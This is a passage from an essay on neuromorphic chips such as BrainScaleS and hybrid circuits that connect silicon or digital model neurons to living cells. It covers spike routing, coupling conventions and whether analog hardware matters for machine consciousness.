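The engineers also could not slow the chip down enough by changing its settings. To match the cell at its own speed, the circuit would need a membrane time constant about 10 times as long as the longest it typically reaches, and an adaptation time constant about 170 times as long.

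A digital simulation that runs faster than a living cell can pause after each update until the next one is due. The charge on an analog membrane can't be paused this way, so on this point a digital simulation is easier to connect to a cell than an accelerated silicon neuron is.

BrainScaleS-2 runs too fast to take a living neuron's place, but its equations are still like a neuron's. Its ratios are the same whether or not anyone can connect it to anything, just as a record played at double speed keeps its rhythms and musical intervals even if nobody can sing along with it. If coupling were the test of whether the scale is real, then slowing the chip down, with every ratio unchanged, would turn a conventional likeness into a physical one, which seems wrong.

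### Spikes sent over the internet

Some hybrid circuits do not send the chip's voltages to the living cell. Serb, Corna and colleagues (2020), in *Memristive synapses connect brain and silicon spiking neurons*, linked three neurons in a chain. A silicon neuron in Zurich excited a living neuron from a rat's hippocampus in Padua, which excited a second silicon neuron in Zurich. The chip's neurons follow a version of AdEx. Each connection had a memristor in Southampton whose resistance set the connection's strength. A memristor is a component that changes its resistance in response to electrical pulses and then keeps the new value.

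The first silicon neuron fired at a fixed rate in each of four phases:

| Phase | Rate of the silicon neuron | Connection to the living neuron | Living neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10 spikes per second | Unchanged | Input too weak to make it fire |
| 20 seconds | 25 spikes per second | Strengthens | Starts to fire |
| 20 seconds | 10 spikes per second | Keeps its strength | Continues to fire |
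| 40 seconds | 4 spikes per second | Weakens | Stops firing |

The first and third phases had the same input, but the living neuron fired only in the third, after the connection had grown stronger. Serb and colleagues report the same result in a second run, which is encouraging but still little evidence.

When the silicon neuron spiked, the chip sent a message that did not include the neuron's voltage. Equipment in Padua then stimulated the living cell through a thin insulating film, repeating the stimulus waveform more times for a stronger connection. An electrode picked up the living neuron's spikes, and the second silicon neuron received a train of pulses. The strength of the second connection set the frequency of these pulses. Doubling every voltage in the first silicon neuron, including its threshold, would have changed nothing in Padua.

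The silicon neuron's firing rate did matter, because the software that adjusted the memristors distinguished high rates from low ones. Also, a neuron running a thousand times faster would have sent 10,000 spikes a second instead of 10, which no living cell could have followed.

Exact spike times mattered less, which helped because messages between the cities took 10 to 90 milliseconds. Delays on one connection varied by less than 2 milliseconds, so the researchers could preserve the order and spacing of spikes on the outward path by timing them all against the clock in Zurich. They could not remove the round-trip delay, so a leech-style pair, in which each neuron has to respond to the other, would have to tolerate it.

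Serb and colleagues' interface contains more conventions than an amplifier does. The researchers chose how many repetitions each resistance should produce, what frequency should represent the strength on the return path, and which firing rates should strengthen a connection. Like the binary32 format, these choices have physical effects because engineers built them into the equipment. Connecting a chip to a living cell does not remove conventions, and in this experiment it added several.

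### Connecting without an amplifier

If a device worked at a cell's own voltages and speed, nobody would have to build a conversion between the two. The conversion would still exist, as multiplication by one and addition of zero.

The silicon neurons in the leech experiments matched the cell's timing, but other devices match a cell's chemistry. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes work by Keene and colleagues, who in 2020 connected an organic electronic device directly to cells that release dopamine. The dopamine changed the strength of the connection, as it can at a living synapse. Because the cell's own chemical acts on the device, nobody has to translate the signal into a voltage first. But the device is an artificial synapse, not a neuron, and matching a cell's chemistry does not make it produce a neuron's spikes.

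How closely an artificial neuron has to match a living one depends on how they are connected. A plain resistor between the two membranes requires the closest match. Some living neurons are connected in this way by electrical synapses, which carry a current proportional to the difference between the two cells' voltages.

A hypothetical silicon neuron rests at 594 millivolts, as in the matched BrainScaleS-2 setting, but runs at the speed of a cell. If a 2-nanosiemens resistor connected it to a cell at −70.6 millivolts, the difference of 665 millivolts would drive about 1.3 nanoamperes into the cell, roughly twice what Brette and Gerstner's neuron needs to keep firing. With this connection, the offset in the voltage rule matters as much as the factor, because the current depends on where zero is set on each side.

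Suppose an engineer then matched the resting voltage and the time constant perfectly but kept the chip's 2.47-picofarad capacitor. For a time constant of 9.37 milliseconds, the silicon neuron's leak would have to be 0.26 nanosiemens. The 2-nanosiemens resistor would add little to the cell's 30-nanosiemens leak but would be nearly eight times the silicon neuron's. The silicon neuron's voltage would mostly follow the cell's, while the cell's voltage would barely respond to the silicon neuron. So an artificial neuron can have biological voltages and timing and still need an amplifier, because its currents are too small.

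| Connection | Must the silicon neuron's own voltages match? | Must its currents match? | Must its speed match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that report spikes | No | No | Yes |
| Synapse with amplifiers | No, if the gain makes up for it | No, if the gain makes up for it | Yes |
| Plain resistor | Yes, including the zero | Yes | Yes |

Only the bottom row fixes the whole scale, and it leaves the least for the experimenter to set. But even in that case, the two membranes matched before anyone soldered in the resistor.

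### Digital neurons in living circuits

Digital simulations have driven living cells since the early 1990s, so the points made so far about coupling do not favour analog circuits over them. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues connected a program to the nerve cells that produce a rhythm in the lobster's stomach. The program modelled one neuron of the circuit, called LP, using data from a crab. Every 0.7 milliseconds, it solved 10 to 15 differential equations and set a current, typically a few nanoamperes, for a living cell.

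The living LP neuron was still in the circuit, so the researchers adjusted the model neuron and its synapses until it fired at the same point in the rhythm as the living one. Then they increased one conductance, which was a number in the computer program. The model neuron fired more spikes in each burst, which inhibited its living partner for longer, delayed the partner's next burst and slowed the whole cycle.

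In another experiment, they connected the model to two living neurons at once. The same burst of model spikes inhibited both cells more and more strongly, apparently for different reasons. One cell's conductance was falling, so a given current changed its voltage more. The other's voltage was rising, which increased the current through the artificial synapse. The model neuron's effect on each cell therefore depended partly on that cell's state, as a living neuron's effect would.

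In one study, digital and analog neurons served the same role. Vassanelli and Mahmud (2016), in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, describe how Le Masson and colleagues coupled living thalamic neurons to both digital and analog model neurons to rebuild a circuit that carries sensory signals through the thalamus to the cortex. The researchers showed that feedback inhibition can cut the cortex off from sensory input, in a state that resembles sleep. *Real-time biomimetic Central Pattern Generators in an FPGA for hybrid experiments* describes how engineers later put the leech's heartbeat network on a reconfigurable digital chip as well.

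A digital neuron's signal reaches the cell in steps. With updates every 0.7 milliseconds, a one-millisecond spike gets one or two updates. Later systems were much faster. Prinz and colleagues report 2,000 to 20,000 updates a second for ordinary Windows computers, which still only crudely approximated fast sodium currents, and up to 50,000 for specialised ones. An analog circuit has no steps, but at 50,000 updates a second the difference is small for most purposes.

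Coupling to a living cell changes the digital case more than the analog one. The leak program on its own had no fixed speed, but Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues had to keep perfect timing among all the parts so that 0.7 milliseconds in the equations took 0.7 milliseconds of real time. A converter also feeds the cell's voltage into the program, so the bit pattern that stands for −64 millivolts appears when the electrode is at −64 millivolts. A programmer who wants the program to use volts instead of millivolts has to change how it handles the converter's output, or the cell will receive the wrong current.

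Like the silicon neuron's voltage, the model neuron's voltage can be on any scale. The program can store it in volts or millivolts, provided that the synapse's threshold and slope are in the same unit. So the living cell fixes the time scale of both machines, but it fixes their voltage scales only relative to the synapse, unless the connection imitates an electrical one.

The digital run could also be interpreted as simulating either a membrane or a cooling test tube. Someone could still say the program simulates a test tube once it is connected to a lobster neuron, but they would have to explain why the tube's temperature controls the neuron. The program now takes the place of a neuron in a working circuit, and it would continue to do so without an observer for as long as the power and the cells lasted.

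Searle need not accept that connecting the program to living cells makes it represent a neuron. On his view, a thermostat's effect on a room does not by itself give the thermostat's states meaning. Lerchner likewise denies that sensors and actuators can ground a system's symbols. The opposite view is attractive in Maley's example of a moth, whose nerve cells guide it away from a real bat. But whichever view is right, it applies equally to a program and a silicon neuron that are connected to cells, so the connection cannot show that the analog one is special.

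### Behind the electrode

A cell in a hybrid circuit receives only a current from its artificial partner. An earlier recording played back in the partner's place would soon fail, because it could not respond when the cell fired early or late. In this respect, working with a living cell is a stricter test than matching a trace, as in Putnam's argument. But any device that turned the cell's voltage into the right current quickly enough would pass, however it worked.

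Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues' program used look-up tables for parts of its equations, while a silicon neuron uses transistors and capacitors. If the currents they produced differed by no more than the cell's own variability, the cell would behave the same way with either.

Only a measurement inside an artificial neuron can show whether it contains a voltage that follows the membrane equation. A probe on the membrane capacitor of the silicon neuron would show that voltage rising and falling, while a probe inside the digital neuron would show capacitors switching between two levels. Connecting either neuron to a living cell does not change these results.

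## A network built from silicon neurons

Claims about minds in machines are usually about networks, since hardly anyone supposes that a single neuron thinks or feels. In a network, spikes have to travel from one neuron to the next. On BrainScaleS the membranes are analog, but a spike leaves its neuron as a short string of bits. Communication between neurons might therefore depend on the conventions of digital simulation, even though the membrane circuits do not.

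### The route of one spike

In the older BrainScaleS system, each chip on the wafer has 512 neurons and 114,688 synapses. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) describes how a spike crosses the wafer. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B on another chip, and A's address is 37, or 100101 in six bits.

1. A's membrane voltage crosses the cut-off, and a detector registers a spike.
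2. Digital circuits put A's address on a bus, a shared line that carries the spikes of up to 64 neurons.
3. The six bits cross the wafer through switches that software set before the run. Repeater circuits refresh the signal at each chip's edge.
4. On B's chip, the bits reach a synapse driver, which serves two rows of synapses. The driver compares the first two bits, 10, with pairs of bits that it stores, one pair for each half row. Where they match, it sends a pulse along that half row.
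5. Each synapse there compares the other four bits, 0101, with four bits of its own. Only those that store 0101 respond.
6. One of these is in B's column. It produces a current pulse whose height depends on a stored four-bit weight and a scale factor for the row.
7. The pulse raises a conductance in B's input circuit, and B's membrane voltage starts to move.

The spike begins and ends as an analog event, with a digital message in between.

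BrainScaleS-2 works similarly. According to *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), each synapse on a prototype chip stores a six-bit label and a six-bit weight. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes a prototype in which the message left the chip with the sender's address, and a separate digital chip gave it a new label for its target.

### Does an address need a reader?

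The number 37 is a convention, but the circuits do require the addresses to match. The software could have swapped A's address with that of neuron 22 (010110 in binary). If it also swapped the stored bits in every driver and synapse set to respond to either neuron, each spike would have the same effect as before. If it changed only A's address to 22, A's spikes would go to the neurons set to respond to 22.

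*The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a network of linked chips. When a spike leaves one chip, a table replaces its 16-bit label with a 15-bit one, and a second table turns that into a 16-bit label for the receiving chip. An engineer could scramble all the 15-bit labels without changing how any neuron behaves, as long as the second table unscrambled them.

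A technician with no manual could work out which neurons affect which others by making each one spike in turn and watching the rest. Somebody chose the connections, but once the switches and stored bits are in place, the connections don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

But this gives the analog network no advantage over a digital one, because changing A's bits in the digital simulation also changed B's but not C's. The wafer shares some of the indirectness that Brinz criticised in computers. A's address reaches many synapses that don't respond to it because their stored bits don't match, so a connected neuron often differs from an unconnected one by only a few bits of memory.

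The choice of addresses can matter before the network runs, because some choices use more synapses than others. Suppose engineers join eight neuron circuits to make B, which gives B two synapses in each half row. Four senders then need two half rows if their addresses start with the same two bits, but four if each address starts with a different two bits. If the half rows run out, the software has to leave some connections out, which Vogginger and Mayr call synapse loss. The network on the wafer then lacks connections that the model has, however anyone reads the addresses.

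### Delays, weights and a borrowed current

Messages between chips also take time to arrive, and Ilmberger and Schemmel measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds. At a speed-up of 1,000, these correspond to about a millisecond in a nervous system. For the neuron that matches Brette and Gerstner's, the delay is 0.10 to 0.14 membrane time constants. If the neurons ran at half the speed, the delay in microseconds would stay the same, but it would fall to between 0.05 and 0.07 time constants. A network therefore has dimensionless numbers of its own, and neurons that match a cell perfectly can still form a network with the wrong timing.

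Spikes can also get lost when traffic is heavy. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) proposes a new way to link the chips and accepts a small loss of spikes, on the grounds that biological synapses are unreliable too. The comparison is imperfect, because congestion removes spikes mainly when many neurons fire at once, whereas a synapse can fail even when the rest of the network is quiet.

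A converter in each synapse turns the digital weights into currents. This conversion gives the bit patterns a physical order, as the comparator did in the digital simulation. The neurons' parameters start as ten-bit digital values, but the wafer stores them in analog memory.

All the conventions of digital simulation return when a synapse learns. In *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*, Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) modelled a synapse whose strength depends on the concentration of calcium. They used the state of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron's adaptation circuit to represent this concentration, because both jump at a spike and then decay. A digital processor on the chip sampled the circuit and solved the equations for the synapse's strength step by step. The researchers found that steps longer than 100 microseconds would spoil the result.

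The processor worked with whole numbers, so small changes could be lost, just as the simulated membrane stopped short of its resting voltage. Atoui and colleagues therefore rounded up or down at random. An increase of 0.1, for example, had a one-in-ten chance of becoming 1 and otherwise became 0.

The decay in the adaptation circuit is intrinsic, but nothing in the circuit makes it a decay of calcium instead of an adaptation current. The synapse's strength was a number in a processor, as in any simulation. A BrainScaleS network can therefore contain analog membranes, digital messages and a digital simulation of learning, so whether it depends on interpretation is a separate question for each part.

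### Could only an analog machine be conscious?

Some people think that whether a system is analog or digital matters to whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is something it is like to be that system. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify 14 objections to digital consciousness by level (input and output, algorithm, or physical make-up) and by how much each would rule out. They place the claim that consciousness requires analog processing at the level of the algorithm and give it the highest degree of force, because if it is true, no digital machine can be conscious.

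For Campero and colleagues, the crux is whether the brain's analog processes are only its way of carrying out functions that a digital machine could also carry out, or whether being analog matters in itself. One argument that it matters in itself is that some differential equations have solutions that an analog computer could calculate but no digital computer can. Campero and colleagues leave open whether brains use such equations and whether consciousness would need them. The silicon neuron doesn't support the argument, because the AdEx equations are smooth between spikes, so a program can approximate their solution as closely as anyone likes by taking smaller steps. Noise hides the finest details of the circuit's voltage anyway.

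Campero and colleagues point out that the objection, even if it succeeds, rules out consciousness only in strictly digital machines and leaves it possible in neuromorphic ones. BrainScaleS combines analog membranes with digital messages, so applying the objection to it requires saying which parts must be analog. If consciousness depends on the exact timing of spikes, digital messages may preserve that timing well enough. But if it requires neurons to influence one another continuously, for instance through electric fields, a network whose neurons only exchange messages can't be conscious, even if its membranes are analog.

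**Chalmers** would accept either kind of machine, because his principle of organizational invariance holds that two systems with the same fine-grained causal organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. In his supporting thought experiment, someone replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond identically. The person's behaviour never changes, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could fade during the replacement. On this view, using an analog circuit instead of a digital one matters only if the analog circuit reproduces some part of the organization that the digital one misses.

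An AdEx circuit could not serve as one of those replacement parts. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide. Neurons release this gas, which passes freely through cell membranes and so can affect cells that have no synapse from the sender. On the wafer, a spike affects only neurons with a matching address. Chalmers's principle could still be true, but it does not yet apply to existing chips.

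Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their causal powers, and that another machine could be conscious only if it had equivalent powers. He took consciousness to be intrinsic, so whatever produces it must be intrinsic too. The voltage dynamics of a silicon neuron meet that condition, but so do the charges moving through a digital computer. Searle objected to the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness, and a digital machine might in principle have the right powers for some other reason.

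On Searle's view, the analog circuit therefore has an advantage only if the relevant powers lie in the membrane's electrical dynamics. Nobody knows whether they do. We know that an artificial heart has to pump, but we don't know what a machine would have to do to be conscious.

**Integrated information theory** uses a number called Φ to measure how much the parts of a physical system constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory identifies a system's consciousness with this causal structure. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three small circuits, all made of binary units, that perform the same function but have different structures. One of them splits into separate pieces, so its Φ as a whole is zero. Under this theory, then, a digital circuit can have the right kind of structure and an analog one can lack it.

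A conventional computer has a low Φ because the parts of a simulated network affect one another only through components such as a serial processor. A wafer's neurons are separate circuits that work in parallel, which could give it a higher Φ. But the theory gives a Φ of zero to any network whose signals travel only forwards. In the network that Schmitt and colleagues trained to recognise digits, spikes went from the input through two middle layers to the output and never back, so on this theory its analog membranes would not have made it conscious.

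It is harder to determine what the theory implies for a wafer with feedback, because the shared buses are also part of the physical structure. Calculating the answer directly is also infeasible. Even if each neuron on one chip counts only as spiking or silent, 512 neurons have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible joint states, and the calculation requires the probability of going from each state to every other.

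**Seth**, a neuroscientist, defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't claim to have proved it, and he sets out several possibilities. Consciousness might be a computation that only certain materials can carry out, in which case neuromorphic hardware might be enough. It might instead depend on functional properties that are not computations, such as continuous processes, fields and fine timing, or on the living material itself.

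An analog chip therefore has some advantage under the first two possibilities and very little under the last. Seth cites research suggesting that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. A silicon neuron may spike at the same moments, but its spikes don't help maintain the circuit.

Seth also thinks that the line between simulating a process and implementing it need not be sharp. In one of his examples, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure reprogrammable digital chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their parts lay on the chip, or only at certain room temperatures. So a chip called digital can come to rely on its analog physics. On all of these views, the answer depends on what the hardware does, and calling it "analog" isn't enough to establish that.

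### Replaying the voltages

A thought experiment separates a silicon neuron's voltage curve from its response to other neurons. Suppose we record every membrane voltage in a network, then force each circuit to repeat its recording regardless of its input from the others. The voltages are the same as before, but the neurons no longer affect one another.

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) ran a test of this kind on a simulated network of five neurons, each with synapses from three others. A green light switched on two input nodes, and all five neurons fired. A red or blue light switched on at most one node, and only one neuron fired. They recorded the voltages under green light, then replayed them in two ways.

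The *feedforward* replay overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of its inputs, so the neurons no longer affect one another. The *feedback* replay uses a voltage clamp, an amplifier that compares a neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if the two differ. With either replay, all five neurons fire as if the light were green, whatever its real colour.

On a BrainScaleS chip, the feedforward version would mean turning off the synapses and using amplifiers to drive each membrane capacitor from a recording. If the synapses stayed on and delivered their original currents, the neurons would still be driving one another, and the amplifiers would add almost nothing.

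The forced voltages would be as real as the original ones and would continue without an observer. But like the states of Putnam's rock, they would match only a single run. If an extra packet of charge arrived, the amplifier would remove it, and the voltage would keep following the recording. A real voltage that follows the right curve is therefore not enough to make a circuit a silicon neuron.

The four views have different implications for the forced network. Gidon and colleagues argue that a functionalist, who thinks mental states depend on how a system is organized, must say that the replay changes or abolishes consciousness, because it reduces the computation to one fixed sequence. Chalmers's principle alone commits him to less. Under that principle, the same organization is enough for the same experience, so the forced network is no longer guaranteed the same experience, but the principle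 doesn't rule out experience in a system with a different organization.

Integrated information theory gives a firmer answer. Neurons that cannot affect one another don't form an integrated whole, even if all of them are firing. As Gidon and colleagues explain, the theory can assign a high Φ to a brain whose neurons are all silent, if they could still influence one another.

For Searle, the effect of the replay depends on which causal powers produce consciousness. If they include the neurons' effects on one another, the replay removes them. If they lie in the voltages or fields themselves, the replay might preserve them. Seth's view also leaves the question open. The replay would destroy any continuous interaction between neurons that consciousness might need, but in a living brain the cells would keep maintaining themselves. If consciousness requires life, the chip was not conscious even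 before the replay began.

During the feedback replay of the green response, Gidon and colleagues showed the network a green light, and the clamp injected no current. The neurons affected one another exactly as they would have without the clamp. Yet with the clamp on, the network could not have responded differently to red, so a functionalist seems forced to say that the clamp altered consciousness even though it did nothing. Gidon and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness.

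An attached amplifier is a physical fact, like the cut wire to the reset switch, so the argument doesn't show that the change in the computation is a matter of interpretation. It still seems odd that an experience should depend on whether the amplifier is attached. Campero and colleagues report the intuition behind this, that consciousness presumably depends on what happens and not on what would have happened. Proponents of integrated information theory openly reject that intuition.

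A digital simulation can repeat a run bit for bit, leaving the clamp nothing to correct, but an analog silicon neuron never repeats itself exactly. On a chip, the clamp would therefore have to keep cancelling new noise and restoring the recorded noise, as Gidon and colleagues expect it would in living tissue. Its corrections might still be so small that it would be hard to believe they could remove an experience.
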